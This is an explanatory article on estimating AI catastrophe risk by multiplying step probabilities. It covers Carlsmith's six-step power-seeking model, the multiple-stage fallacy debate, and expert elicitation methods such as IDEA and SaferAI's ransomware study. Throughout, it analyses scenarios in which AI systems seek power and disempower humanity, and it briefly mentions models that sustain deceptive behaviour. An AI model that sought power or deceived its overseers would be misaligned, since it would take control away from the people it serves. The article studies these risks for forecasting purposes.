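# Expert elicitation and calibration in simple probability models of AI risk

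## What a simple probability model of AI risk is and what its uncertainty means

People who study the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) often want to estimate the probability that it ends in catastrophe, but they have no record of past AI catastrophes to calculate it from. A common substitute is to break the path to catastrophe into a few steps, ask experts for the probability of each step, and multiply the probabilities. This is called a multiplicative model, and questioning the experts by a structured procedure is called expert elicitation. The arithmetic is easy, but it is hard to judge how uncertain the answer is, and it can be wrong by a factor of ten or more.

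Public estimates of the risk, nicknamed p(doom), vary widely. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) lists 99.99% from the AI safety scientist Roman Yampolskiy, around 20% from Elon Musk, and 10% to 25% from Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field, gave 10% to 20%, but also told CNN that anyone who estimates such probabilities is "really just making a wild guess". Other people have little to dispute in a single number, but a model that breaks the risk into steps at least lets two people find the step on which they disagree.

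### Carlsmith's six steps

Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) presents a widely discussed model of this type. Carlsmith wrote it at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, and has since moved to Anthropic (*Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, 2025). He asks how likely it is that AI systems seeking power for themselves will cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. An existential catastrophe here is, roughly, an event that drastically lowers the value of humanity's possible futures. He chose 2070 because he and many of his readers can expect to live long enough to see whether the claims come true.

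His argument concerns what he calls "APS systems", which have three properties. They outperform the best humans at tasks that confer power, such as science, strategy or persuasion; they make and carry out plans; and they understand how gaining power over people would affect those plans. The argument has six premises.

| Step (by 2070) | Probability, given all earlier steps | Probability that every step so far is true |
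|---|---|---|
| 1. Building APS systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
| 4. Some deployed systems do seek power, and cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
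| 5. This grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Multiplying the probabilities gives 0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 = 0.051, which Carlsmith reports as about 5%. He would add a percentage point or two for scenarios that the premises leave out.

He tells readers that he gave some inputs much more thought than others. The 65% for the first step comes from his own forecast of AI progress, and he invites readers with other forecasts to substitute their own. He holds back 20% at the second step mostly because collections of specialised tools, none of them a planner in the relevant sense, might do the work instead. He finds the third step much harder to think about. Present training methods select systems for measured behaviour without giving anyone direct control over their objectives,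 which makes trouble likely, but ordinary testing should also expose many faults before deployment. At the fourth step, he expects less careful developers to go ahead anyway, though smaller failures would give warnings. At the fifth, he points to the gap between a trillion dollars of damage, about six Hurricane Katrinas, and the loss of all human control. He admits that he has not thought very much about the sixth.

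In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note that his estimate had risen to more than 10%. The note gives only the new total, so readers cannot tell which steps' probabilities he changed. He repeated "greater than 10%" in a shorter version of the report for the Oxford University Press volume *Essays on Longtermism*.

### Conditional probability, odds and log-odds

Each input in the table is a conditional probability, the probability of a step given that all earlier steps have happened. For two events the rule is

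P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B | A),

where the bar reads "given". Applying it five times over gives the product of all six inputs. The condition matters a great deal to what a number means. Carlsmith's 40% at the fifth step is not his probability that AI will disempower humanity. It is his probability of that outcome in a world where badly aimed AI systems are already in use and have already done a trillion dollars of damage.

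The probability assigned to a claim depends on which other premises are assumed true. In an appendix, Carlsmith redoes the argument with three premises and lowers his probability for the difficulty of building safe systems from 40% to 35%. The shorter argument drops the premise about strong incentives, and he thinks a dangerous system is less likely to look worth deploying without them. Such adjustments are easy to forget, and Carlsmith lists failing to imagine earlier premises as true among the biases that may affect multi-step estimates.

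Adding a margin of error to a probability can give an impossible value, because probabilities stop at 0 and 1. For example, an 80% input with a hypothetical margin of 25 percentage points either way has an upper end of 105%. Odds, which are p divided by (1 − p), have no upper limit but still stop at 0. A probability of 80% is odds of 4 to 1, 50% is 1 to 1 and 5% is 1 to 19. Log-odds, the logarithm of the odds, have no limit in either direction. With natural logarithms, 50% becomes 0, 80% becomes 1.39, and 5% and 95% become −2.94 and +2.94.

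On the log-odds scale, an expert can give every input the same amount of doubt, and the resulting probabilities always stay between 0 and 1. Suppose an expert thinks their odds could be off by a factor of four in either direction. An estimate of 80% then has a range of 50% to 94%, and an estimate of 5% has a range of 1.3% to 17%. Both ranges are lopsided in percentage points but symmetric in log-odds. The scale also shows how large a change of mind is. Going from 5% to 10% roughly doubles the odds, which is the same shift as going from 50% to 68% or from 95% to 97.6%.

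If an observation is four times as likely when a claim is true as when it is false, it multiplies the odds on the claim by four. But the model multiplies the steps of the chain as probabilities, so anyone who widens an input's uncertainty in log-odds has to convert the input back to a probability before multiplying.

### What a range around a probability can refer to

An estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe by 2070 might be 5%, with a range from 1% to 40%. Authors use such ranges for quite different things, often without saying which. When a surveyor gives the height of a hill as 300 metres, plus or minus two, the range refers to a true height that somebody could measure better. But a catastrophe by 2070 will either happen or not, so nobody will ever observe a frequency of 5% or 10% to compare with the estimate.

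Often the range is the spread between experts' estimates. Andrew Lohn's *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (2026), a paper for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, cites a study in which a "concerned" group put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 25% and a "skeptic" group put it at 0.1%, a 250-fold difference. Lohn suspects that loose terminology causes some of the disagreement. It may also affect the inputs to Carlsmith's model. In *Alignment report reviewer questions*, Open Philanthropy told outside reviewers that the claims were imprecise and that it wanted only a "loose sense" of where they stood on each, so two reviewers who answer 30% and 60% may have different events in mind.

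Close agreement between estimates does not prove knowledge either. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah put his own numbers into Carlsmith's argument before looking at Carlsmith's, and reported in the Alignment Newsletter that he got 3%, or more like 4% after second thoughts. He called the difference from Carlsmith's 5% tiny compared with "our high overall uncertainty". Neither man would accept a range of 3% to 5% as a description of his uncertainty.

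A range can also express one person's doubt about the inputs. When Carlsmith tried low and high values for his premises, the product varied from about 1% to about 40%. Drawing the inputs at random from distributions narrowed this range somewhat, though he warns that the exercise missed some of the correlations between them. Separately, he reports that his central estimate drifts between roughly 1% and 10% depending on his mood and the considerations on his mind. That drift measures how consistently he reports a judgement, but it leaves out any error he makes every time. He later revised his estimate to above 10%, which is outside the drift but well inside the wider range. The later estimate isn't necessarily correct, but the revision is a reason not to assume that a steady estimate is accurate.

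Each input is itself a probability, so doubt about it raises the original puzzle again. If an expert says 40% for the third step, "but perhaps 20% or 60%", it is unclear what would make 60% the right answer. In *Use resilience, instead of imprecision, to communicate uncertainty*, Gregory Lewis (2023) offers a usable reading, in which the range describes how far the estimate would move with more work or better judgement. A forecaster might put the chance of a famine at 12% and expect that estimate to shift by six percentage points after another five hours of study. Or she might give 12% together with a 95% range for what a group of top forecasters would conclude. Carlsmith similarly notes in a footnote that it sounds odd to be 50% sure that one's own credence is above 90%, but that it makes sense to be 50% sure that six months of thought would raise it above 90%.

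In Lewis' examples, the chance that a coin lands heads is 50%, and more study will leave it near 50%. The chance that it is now before noon in a town one has never heard of might also be 50%, but looking up the time online will move it within seconds to nearly 0% or nearly 100%.

Two probabilities of 5% can rest on very different knowledge. Suppose two tickets are each worth $100 if a certain event happens (all numbers here are invented for illustration). For the first ticket, the event is a fault in a factory process, and engineers know the rate is 5% because they have watched many thousands of runs. For the second, it is an event that nobody understands well. An expert is 90% confident in a benign account, under which the event has a 1% chance, and 10% confident in a dangerous account, under which it has a 41% chance. Her overall probability is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 41% = 5%, so a fair price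 today is $5 for either ticket.

Suppose a new study finds a result four times as likely under the dangerous account as under the benign one. The odds on the dangerous account rise from 1:9 to 4:9, her confidence in it from 10% to 31%, and the probability of the event from 5% to 13%. If the result had favoured the benign account just as strongly, the probability of the event would have dropped to about 2%. The factory figure would barely change after one more study. Someone who has to buy today and cannot learn anything first may ignore the difference between the tickets, but someone who can wait for the study should take it into account.

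None of this is a reason to make the central number less precise. Lewis points out that rounding errors carry forward when one multiplies judgements together. For example, rounding each of Carlsmith's six inputs to the nearest ten percentage points (with halves rounded up) changes the product from 5.1% to 6.3% and raises the probability of the last step to 100%.

### Randomness, ignorance and the shape of the model

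The factory ticket and the coin are cases of randomness, which risk analysts call aleatoric uncertainty. The clock is a case of ignorance, or epistemic uncertainty. Most real questions mix the two, as in an example from Lohn. Someone is about to roll a die but has seen only three of its sides, one with a star and two blank. Based on those sides, the chance of a star is one in three. Depending on the hidden sides, the true chance could be anything from one in six to four in six. Seeing the hidden sides would remove the epistemic uncertainty, but the roll would still be random.

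Lohn argues that ignorance accounts for by far the larger part of the uncertainty about AI risk. An experiment may show that models keep up a deceptive behaviour 85% of the time, but experts would still not know when a model would begin to deceive or how society would react. He concludes that a single probability often misleads, and recommends two measures, Belief and Plausibility, that separate the evidence for a catastrophe from the evidence against it. His diagnosis is convincing, but it does not justify dropping the probability, because people who fund research or write rules act on some view of the odds whether or not they state it. Carlsmith offers numbers he calls unstable for much the same reason, arguing that actions about the future express bets on it "even absent explicit forecasts". Given this ignorance, a forecast should include both a probability and a statement of how easily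 it would change.

Parameter uncertainty is doubt about a model's inputs, such as whether the third step deserves 40% or 75%. Structural uncertainty is doubt about whether the model has the right steps and links. Carlsmith's chain has known structural gaps. Developers might release a dangerous system that did not look attractive, build one out of scientific curiosity with no strong incentive, or lose control of a system that lacks one of the three APS properties. He therefore treats the product of the steps as a lower bound on the probability of catastrophe from power-seeking AI, given his inputs. But the whole story also strikes him as "a very specific way things could go", and he thinks such visions of the future generally turn out wrong, which would suggest a lower risk.

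The two kinds of doubt are not always easy to separate. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, David Thorstad (2026) challenges the idea that capable agents will tend to seek power because power helps with almost any goal. He argues that none of the leading defences establishes a version of this idea strong enough to support the argument from power-seeking. A reader he persuades could keep the chain and lower its third and fourth inputs, or could decide that the chain describes the wrong problem.

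The structure of a model can affect its result more than any single input. In *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why*, the blogger Liam Robins (2026) reports that his estimate was 3.38% about a year earlier. He had raised some of the probabilities in his list of 11 claims, but he attributes most of the increase to a change in method. His earlier model reduced the result of his own arguments by more than a factor of ten, which he now considers a mistake. Those arguments alone now give him 42.22%. Even careful ranges around the 11 inputs would not have covered an error in how he adjusted their result.

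A range is useful only if its stated confidence is reliable. Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If a forecaster is well calibrated, about a fifth of the events they call 20% likely should happen, and about 80% of their 80% ranges should contain the true value.

Overprecision is giving ranges that are too narrow for what the expert knows. An expert whose 80% ranges contain the truth only half the time is overprecise, even if the midpoints are accurate.

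Making every range very wide guards against overprecision but makes the ranges less useful. A range from 0% to 100% is never wrong, but it can't guide a decision. How wide a range can acceptably be depends on the decision. To take two hypothetical cases, a foundation might fund the same safety research whether the risk was 1% or 40%, so narrowing that range would not help it. A regulator whose rule takes effect at 5% would need to know whether the risk is probably above or below 5%, and how likely further study is to change that answer. Each stage of the work, from drawing up the steps to reporting the result, should therefore take into account how wide the range should be for the decision at hand.

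## Breaking the risk into steps without biasing the product

An expert can give six plausible probabilities, multiply them correctly and still get an answer that is far too low. Suppose each step in a six-step chain deserves 80%, but the expert says 65% each time to seem open-minded (both numbers are invented). The product should be 0.8⁶ = 26%, but hers is 0.65⁶ = 7.5%, too low by a factor of about 3.5. Her excessive caution at each step has made her overconfident that the catastrophe will not happen.

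The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky used a forecast about Donald Trump to describe what he called the multiple-stage fallacy. In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Trump would have to pass to win the Republican nomination, gave him a 50% chance at each, and arrived at about 2%. Some months later Trump had passed four of the six, and prediction markets put his chance of the nomination at 74%, whereas two remaining stages at 50% each imply 25%. Yudkowsky blamed three faults: people do not condition later steps on earlier ones, they avoid probabilities near 1, and they leave out other routes to the outcome.

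### Avoiding probabilities near 1

Nate Soares, a colleague of Yudkowsky's at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), applied the criticism to AI risk in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* He argues that someone who tries to look "reasonably uncertain" about each of n steps will tend towards 50% on every step, and so towards a product of 1 in 2ⁿ, which is about 1.6% for six steps and 12.5% for three. Carlsmith's estimate of 5% falls between these, and Soares worries that it mostly reflects the number of steps.

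Carlsmith's inputs, however, range from 40% to 95% rather than clustering at 50%. His shorter argument, with three premises, also comes to about 5%. If his estimates had drifted towards the middle, the argument with fewer steps should have produced a clearly higher figure. The agreement is only weak evidence in his favour, because he already knew the first answer when he worked out the second.

People easily underestimate how high the probabilities in a long chain have to be. For six steps to give a product of 50%, they must average 89%, and ten steps must average 93%. In Silver's case, Yudkowsky estimates that the market price implied about 90% for collecting enough delegates and then 80% for winning the convention. He points out that both figures would have sounded overconfident without the market, especially to readers who know that events people call 90% certain often happen less than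 90% of the time. Such readers may lower every estimate, which biases the product further downwards.

### Conditioning on the earlier steps

A probability near 1 for a step is often reasonable only once the earlier steps have happened. In an invented example, an expert thinks two possible worlds are equally likely. In the "hard" world, AI is difficult to control and each of six steps towards catastrophe has a 90% chance. In the "easy" world, each step has a 30% chance. Asked about any single step, she correctly answers 60%, the average of the two. Multiplying six of those answers gives 0.6⁶ ≈ 4.7%.

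The correct figure is the average of the two products, ½ × 0.9⁶ + ½ × 0.3⁶ = 26.6%. Each step is three times as likely to happen in the hard world as in the easy one, so each step that happens triples the odds that she is in the hard world and makes the later steps more likely.

| Step | Chance of the hard world before this step | Correct conditional probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|---|
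| 1 | 50% | 0.60 | 60% |
| 2 | 75% | 0.75 | 45% |
| 3 | 90% | 0.84 | 38% |
| 4 | 96% | 0.88 | 33% |
| 5 | 99% | 0.89 | 30% |
| 6 | nearly 100% | 0.90 | 26.6% |

Putting a range around each input would not have corrected her estimate. If she had said "60%, but anywhere from 50% to 70%" at every step, the product would have ranged from 1.6% to 11.8%, and even 11.8% is less than half the correct answer. If she had adjusted only partly, raising her estimate to 75% after the first step and leaving it there, she would have gotten 14%, which is still too low.

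Yudkowsky thinks this kind of half-adjustment is common even among people who know the rule, because people change their beliefs less when they imagine a surprise than when they experience one. A reader replying to his post gave an example from cryonics, which is freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them. The blogger Jeff Kaufman had estimated the chance of a successful revival with a long chain of steps, and his numbers implied about a 3% chance that the freezing and storage would go well. The reader argued that if they did go well, there would probably be a reason, such as cryonics having become a large and successful industry, and that this would change nearly all the later numbers.

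Kaufman replied in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016) that he had made every estimate conditional on the earlier steps. For instance, he put a low probability on simulating a revived mind being too expensive, because a world that got that far would probably have cheap computing. But he agreed that it is very hard to imagine and fully absorb several surprises in a row, and he saw this as a reason to take such predictions less seriously.

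In Carlsmith's chain, the common cause might be a fact about the world, such as how quickly AI systems improve once they become dangerous, or how competently governments respond. It might also be a fact about who is right. In his replies to Soares, Carlsmith observes that the difficulty of making AI safe has no obvious physical connection with the date at which powerful AI arrives. But a sceptic who learns that Yudkowsky was right about one of them has some reason to trust him on the other. The steps are then linked through the sceptic's own beliefs, even if nothing in the world links them. (Correlation between different experts' answers is a separate matter, for the stage at which someone combines them.)

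Carlsmith's remedy is to make such a common cause a separate premise. In the two-world example, the expert would estimate the probability of each world, calculate the product within each, and take the weighted average. She would get 26.6% without having to revise any probabilities in her head. This works only for common causes she can name.

### Is it really a fallacy?

Multiplying the probabilities of the steps is always valid if each is conditional on the earlier steps, however strongly the steps depend on one another. People sometimes object that only the probabilities of independent events can be multiplied. That is true of unconditional probabilities, but conditional probabilities already account for the dependence. A reader of Yudkowsky's post complained that the name doesn't make clear whether the supposed fallacy is dividing an event into stages or making mistakes while doing so.

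Yudkowsky rejects the method altogether and says he has never used it. His evidence is thin, since he gives only two examples and Kaufman disputes one of them. Even the Trump case does not prove that 2% was a bad estimate in August 2015, because unlikely things sometimes happen. It is stronger evidence that 50% was a poor estimate for the last two stages given the first four.

The evidence for breaking questions into steps is not much better. One commenter recalled that top forecasters in the Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting tournament, did this all the time, but gave no scores. Kaufman cites conversion funnels, in which a business estimates how many visitors will buy something by multiplying the rates at which they pass each stage. He says this works much better than guessing the overall rate. However, a business can measure each conditional rate directly by observing the people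 who reached that stage. AI forecasters have no cases in which misaligned AI has already done a trillion dollars of damage, so they have to imagine that condition when they estimate what would follow.

### Leaving out other routes

*Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* defines a conjunctive model as one in which a disaster requires several conditions to hold together. The disaster can't be more probable than any single condition. In a disjunctive model, any one of several conditions is enough, so the disaster is at least as probable as the most likely condition. The page gives Carlsmith's argument as an example of a conjunctive model and a model by Soares as an example of a disjunctive one. Real disasters usually mix the two. For example, a disaster might happen if A and B are both true, or if C is true.

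If a catastrophe has three independent routes with a 5% chance each (another invented case), the chance that at least one leads to it is 1 − 0.95³ = 14.3%. An analyst who models only one route reports 5%. Silver made a milder version of this mistake. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy*, a later explanation of the same idea, notes that Trump collected enough delegates in the fifth stage to avoid a convention fight, so he never needed to win the sixth.

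Leaving out the alternatives to a step lowers the estimate only if the outcome could happen without that step. Carlsmith argues that hardly any route can avoid his last three premises, because practically any story in which AI destroys humanity's future includes a trillion dollars of damage and the disempowerment of humanity. He takes more seriously the routes that avoid his second or third premise, such as people causing a catastrophe even though safe systems were easy to build. He doubts that such scenarios make up more than half of the risk. If they made up half, the total would be about 10% instead of 5%, so even on his view the omission could matter as much as a large change to one input. Whether the chain has the right structure is a separate question about errors in the model itself.

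Adding routes can bias the total upwards. Soares notes that moderate uncertainty about each of six sufficient conditions pushes the total towards 63 in 64, just as it pushes a six-step chain towards 1 in 64. Small probabilities are also easy to exaggerate. If an analyst lists ten independent routes and gives each 5% when the right figure is 1%, she will report a 40% risk instead of just under 10%. Readers may not notice the exaggeration, because each entry looks modest. Someone who wants a particular answer can raise the total by adding routes or lower it by adding steps.

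### Bentham's Bulldog and Max Harms

In 2026 two writers argued over whether a particular chain had these faults. The philosophy blogger known as Bentham's Bulldog had reviewed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in which Yudkowsky and Soares argue that superintelligent AI built with present methods would kill everyone. He named five things that could prevent this and gave each a probability, on the assumption that the others had failed:

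- 10% that nobody ever builds superintelligent agents
- 70% that ordinary training makes them safe enough
- 70% that researchers find better safety methods in time
- 60% that people shut the systems down after some near-misses
- 20% that even a hostile superintelligence could not defeat humanity

The chance that all five fail is 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.8 = 2.6%.

Max Harms, an alignment researcher at MIRI, accused Bentham's Bulldog of all three faults. Bentham's Bulldog had anticipated the charge, saying that he was explicitly conditioning on the failure of the other stages and that his case differed from Silver's, where passing the first few stages made the rest very likely. Harms answered that saying one has conditioned doesn't mean one has done it. The third item is conditional on ordinary training having already failed, yet the reasons given for optimism under it include steering AI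 systems through reinforcement learning, which is a form of ordinary training. Harms suggested that merging the two items into a single 91% chance of making AI safe would be more natural.

Merging them doesn't change the product, since 1 − 0.3 × 0.3 is 91%, but it shows that anyone who gives both numbers is accepting a combined 91%. Someone who would hesitate to say "91%" outright has found a problem with one of them. The double counting is the most damaging of Harms's points because it gives a reason to lower a specific input. As an illustration, lowering the third item from 70% to 40% and the fourth from 60% to 40% would raise the risk to 7.8%, three times the original.

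Harms's complaint about missing routes is weaker. One of his examples is people deliberately misusing AI, but Bentham's Bulldog had estimated that risk separately, at 8%, and his 2.6% figure covered only misaligned AI. Harms has a stronger example in the gradual loss of human control through competition, which the five items do not clearly cover.

Harms also shows how the same method can produce a high probability of doom. If humanity has a 99% chance of surviving superintelligence each year, its chance of surviving a century of it is 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 37%, so the chance of doom is 63%. But nobody has a particular reason to use 99% for the year 2093, if humanity has survived every year before it, even though the figure sounds cautious.

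### Ten steps to transformative AI

Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders's *Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely* uses a longer chain of steps for a different question. They count artificial general intelligence (AGI) as transformative if it can do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less. They estimate a 60% chance that the necessary algorithms are invented, 40% that AI learns faster than humans, 16% that running costs fall below $25 an hour, 60% that robots become cheap and 46% that there are enough chips and electricity. They put the chances of avoiding derailment by regulation, AI-caused delay, war, pandemics and depressions at between 70% and 95% each. The product of all ten probabilities is 0.4%.

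"Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely" multiplies the probabilities of ten steps, and its low result seems to come more from three low estimates than from the length of the list. The estimates for running costs (16%), learning speed (40%) and chip production (46%) multiply to 2.9%, so the result would stay below 3% even if the other seven steps were certain. A critic should therefore dispute those three estimates. The paper also describes its estimates as conditional on the earlier steps. It acknowledges that progress in AI, running costs and manufacturing are strongly correlated, and that its unconditional forecast for chip production would be far below 46%.

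The order of the steps is more troubling. Read literally, the first five already amount to transformative AGI by 2043. If all five happen, no war or depression prevented it, so the last five inputs should be 100%. Multiplying all ten makes sense only if the first five describe what would happen without interruptions. The literal reading gives 1.1%, which is nearly three times the product of all ten but still low.

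### How people judge compound events

Psychologists have found errors in both directions. In an experiment that Maya Bar-Hillel published in 1973, people chose between bets on coloured marbles. Most preferred a bet on drawing red seven times in a row from a bag that was 90% red (putting the marble back each time) to a bet on drawing red once from a bag that was half red. The run of seven has only a 48% chance. People also preferred the single draw to a bet on drawing at least one red marble in seven tries from a bag that was 10% red, which has a 52% chance.

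People tend to overestimate the probability of conjunctions and underestimate that of disjunctions when they judge them as a whole, which is a good argument for multiplying. This is compatible with Yudkowsky's multiple-stage fallacy, which comes from misjudging the steps themselves. Bar-Hillel's subjects knew the probability of each draw, and the draws were independent, so their mistake was in combining the steps.

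In their 1994 paper on support theory, Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler found that people judged an event more likely when its parts were named, which they called unpacking the event. People put the chance that a death was due to natural causes at 58% on average. When others judged heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, the answers added up to 73%.

Unpacking a model of AI risk raises the apparent risk if the modeller lists routes to catastrophe, and lowers it if they list ways the catastrophe could fail to happen. Kaufman found this effect in his first cryonics model, which had so many "other" categories that the chance of failure for unlisted reasons had reached 75%. He reduced that chance in a later version.

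### Checking a chain

An expert can start by estimating the whole risk directly, before seeing any product. Suppose she says 20%, and her six steps then multiply to 5%. The geometric mean of her inputs is 61%, and it would have to be 76% to match her direct estimate. She can then check whether any step should be that much higher, assuming the earlier steps have happened. Bar-Hillel's result is a reason not to prefer the direct estimate automatically, since the story as a whole may have sounded too plausible.

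She can also divide the same risk in two ways and compare the results. Soares did this with his own estimates and got 77% from Carlsmith's three premises but 69% from the six. He took the gap as a sign that he had not fully escaped the fallacy either. A quick way to run this check is to merge neighbouring steps, as Harms did, or to make a suspected common cause the first step.

Finally, she can build a chain for safety as well as for catastrophe. Carlsmith's appendix restates his argument in terms of a good outcome, but Soares objects that this only turns the chain into a list of alternatives, any one of which is enough for survival. He would prefer a separate chain of conditions that must all hold for humanity to survive. His example requires at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy technical problem and a competent research culture. He gives these probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60%, as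 an illustration and not as his own view, for a product of 22.5%. Carlsmith replies that humanity might survive even if some of these conditions fail, so the result depends heavily on whether all three are necessary.

A commenter on Harms's essay *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk* objected that if catastrophe needs every step, survival needs only one of them to fail, so the case for survival must be disjunctive. This is correct for a single list of steps. A second chain is still useful because it starts from a different list, and neither list covers every possible future.

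The comparison works only if the chains end in different outcomes. Suppose the expert's catastrophe chain gives 5% and her safety chain, which ends with humanity keeping control, gives 60% (these numbers are also invented). If her inputs are right, the risk is between 5% and 40%. The remaining 35% covers futures that neither chain describes, and she has to estimate what share of it ends in catastrophe. If she thinks a quarter does, her total risk is about 14%, nearly three times the 5% from the catastrophe chain alone.

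## Asking experts for probabilities and ranges

A model that breaks AI catastrophe into a chain of steps needs a probability for each step, and most of these have to come from people's judgement. Their answers depend on how the modeller words the question, whom she asks and what the experts hear from one another, so researchers use procedures that settle these matters in advance. In most of these procedures, the modeller first defines an event that somebody could later check, then chooses experts with different views and briefs them. The experts give private estimates with their reasons, discuss them, and then estimate again.

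### Defining an event that could be checked

A good question states the event, the deadline and what would count as the event having happened. In *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), one of the Forecasting Research Institute's regular surveys of a panel of AI experts, the median expert gave a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. In June 2026, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreigners' access to two of Anthropic's models. The question's wording excludes this because Anthropic had already released the models, though an expert who had been thinking of government intervention in general might have counted it.

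Conditions need the same care. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts to rate 24 risks, once assuming that nobody adds new safeguards and once assuming "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" by governments and organisations. They kept the second description short because a specific figure, such as a share of national income, might have anchored the answers, but they accept that experts may therefore have imagined different policies. In a multiplicative model, vague wording in an early step makes every later step vague too, because each later probability is conditional on the early one.

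A question can fail because the response scale doesn't fit it. Saeri and colleagues also asked about harm to AI systems themselves, but none of the ten areas of harm on their scale covered AI systems. The experts' written comments showed that they had struggled to apply the scale and that several low ratings reflected this confusion. The team left the ratings out of its main figures. Without the comments, it might have reported that experts considered the risk unimportant.

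### Choosing and briefing the experts

People with similar training and similar friends may give similar answers, and the small spread will look like a sign that they know the answer, so the modeller needs people who are likely to disagree. The steps in a chain also call for knowledge of different fields. In Carlsmith's model, forecasters of AI progress are well placed to judge the first step, but the fifth depends on how governments and armies would respond to an AI system that is already doing enormous damage. Using different experts for different steps makes sense, as long as those who estimate a late step know exactly what to assume about the earlier ones.

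The briefing should give experts these assumptions, the definitions and the relevant evidence, but it can also influence them too much. SaferAI, a research organisation working on AI risk management, gave cybersecurity experts finished models to review and later acknowledged that seeing the numbers first may have biased the reviewers towards those numbers. It suggests having several experts build models independently and then looking for a consensus, which would cost more. A cheaper precaution is to brief experts on the evidence but withhold all earlier estimates until they have written down their own.

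### Delphi, IDEA and SHELF

The best-known procedures differ mainly in how the experts communicate and what they produce. In Delphi, which researchers at the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s, experts answer a questionnaire separately and anonymously, read a summary of the group's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. Because nobody knows who gave which answer, status has less influence. But it is hard to tell from a written summary that two experts have understood a question differently.

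IDEA stands for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate". The experts study the question and answer alone, discuss their differences with a facilitator, and answer again in private. They don't have to agree, because an analyst combines the final answers. Murray, Barrett and colleagues chose IDEA for SaferAI's work and describe it as a modified Delphi in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025).

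SHELF, the Sheffield Elicitation Framework, also starts with private judgements followed by discussion, but the group then agrees on a single probability distribution. The facilitator asks what a rational, impartial observer would believe after hearing the whole discussion. This can work well for a small group whose members mostly share the same evidence. For AI risk, however, the agreed distribution conceals how far apart the experts were, and their disagreement is a large part of the uncertainty. Delphi and IDEA both preserve the individual answers.

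### IDEA's four questions

For each quantity, IDEA asks an expert four things:

1. What is the lowest plausible value?
2. What is the highest plausible value?
3. What is your best guess?
4. How confident are you that the true value lies between your lowest and highest values?

The expert gives the extremes first so that she considers reasons for both a low and a high answer before she has a best guess to defend. She chooses her own range, and the fourth question then asks how confident she is in it. Experts asked directly for a 90% range tend to give one that is too narrow, and the protocol's developers credit the four-question format with reducing this bias.

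Experts will choose different levels of confidence, so the analyst has to convert their ranges to a common level before comparing them. In an invented example, an expert estimates that 200 criminal groups will carry out a certain type of attack. Her lowest value is 100, her highest is 400, and she is 60% confident in the range. A common method is to stretch both sides of the range in proportion. To get an 80% range, the analyst multiplies the distance from her best guess to each end by 80/60, which gives a range of 67 to 467.

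Stretching an expert's range to a higher confidence level can give impossible values when the quantity is a probability. Suppose an expert's best guess is 80%, and she is 50% confident that the true value lies between 50% and 95%. Stretching this to an 80% confidence range gives 32% to 104%. Doing the same calculation in log-odds gives 30% to 98%, because log-odds keep the range between 0% and 100%. Both methods rely on the expert's stated confidence, and only test questions with known answers can show whether that confidence is justified.

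The fourth question makes sense for a success rate, such as the share of attacks that get past a company's defences, because somebody with enough records could measure it. A single event, such as an existential catastrophe by 2070, has no measurable rate for the range to contain. IDEA usually omits the fourth question for such events. Giving lowest and highest values still helps the expert think, but the analyst should explain what those values represent, such as how far the estimate might move after more study.

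### SaferAI's ransomware study

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, a SaferAI study by Murray, Quarks and colleagues (December 2025), is a detailed example of the whole procedure. It models nine types of cyberattack. Human experts estimated the effect of AI on only one, ransomware attacks on small businesses, in which criminals lock or steal a company's data and demand payment. The model multiplies the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the probability that an attempt succeeds and the damage from a successful attack. The probability of success is itself the product of the probabilities of completing steps such as getting into the network and moving around inside it.

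The team first filled in the model for a world where AI gives attackers no real help. It then asked how each number would change as AI improved, using two benchmarks, or sets of test tasks, to define the improvement. Cybench has 40 hacking puzzles, which the team ranked by how long the fastest human team took to solve them. BountyBench has 40 real software vulnerabilities, ranked mainly with a language model. The experts had to assume that attackers had an AI system able to solve every task up to a certain difficulty, and then estimate values such as the number of attackers.

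Anyone can check whether an AI system solves a given puzzle, but experts still have to judge how much that ability would help a criminal, especially with steps unlike anything in the benchmarks, such as deceiving an employee. This design lets experts answer for AI systems that don't yet exist, and their estimates remain usable when better systems arrive.

Nine of the 43 cybersecurity experts SaferAI approached took part. The model has ten factors, each with five levels of task difficulty, so a full set was 50 estimates per expert, each with a range and a reason. The experts worked alone, then met in an online workshop led by superforecasters (people with a strong record in forecasting tournaments), and then estimated everything again. Murray and colleagues say the process takes weeks or months, so they did not ask about steps that already had at least an 85% chance of success without AI.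 Leaving these out has little effect on the result, since raising a step from 85% to 100% increases the product by only 18%.

The team took more of a risk with conditional probabilities by asking experts to assume only that the previous step had succeeded. That is enough if experts take it to mean that every earlier step succeeded too. An expert who takes it literally may adjust too little, as in the two-world example, where raising the estimate only once gave about half the correct product. Fixing the AI's ability level accounts for some of what the steps have in common, but not for things like an unusually careless victim.

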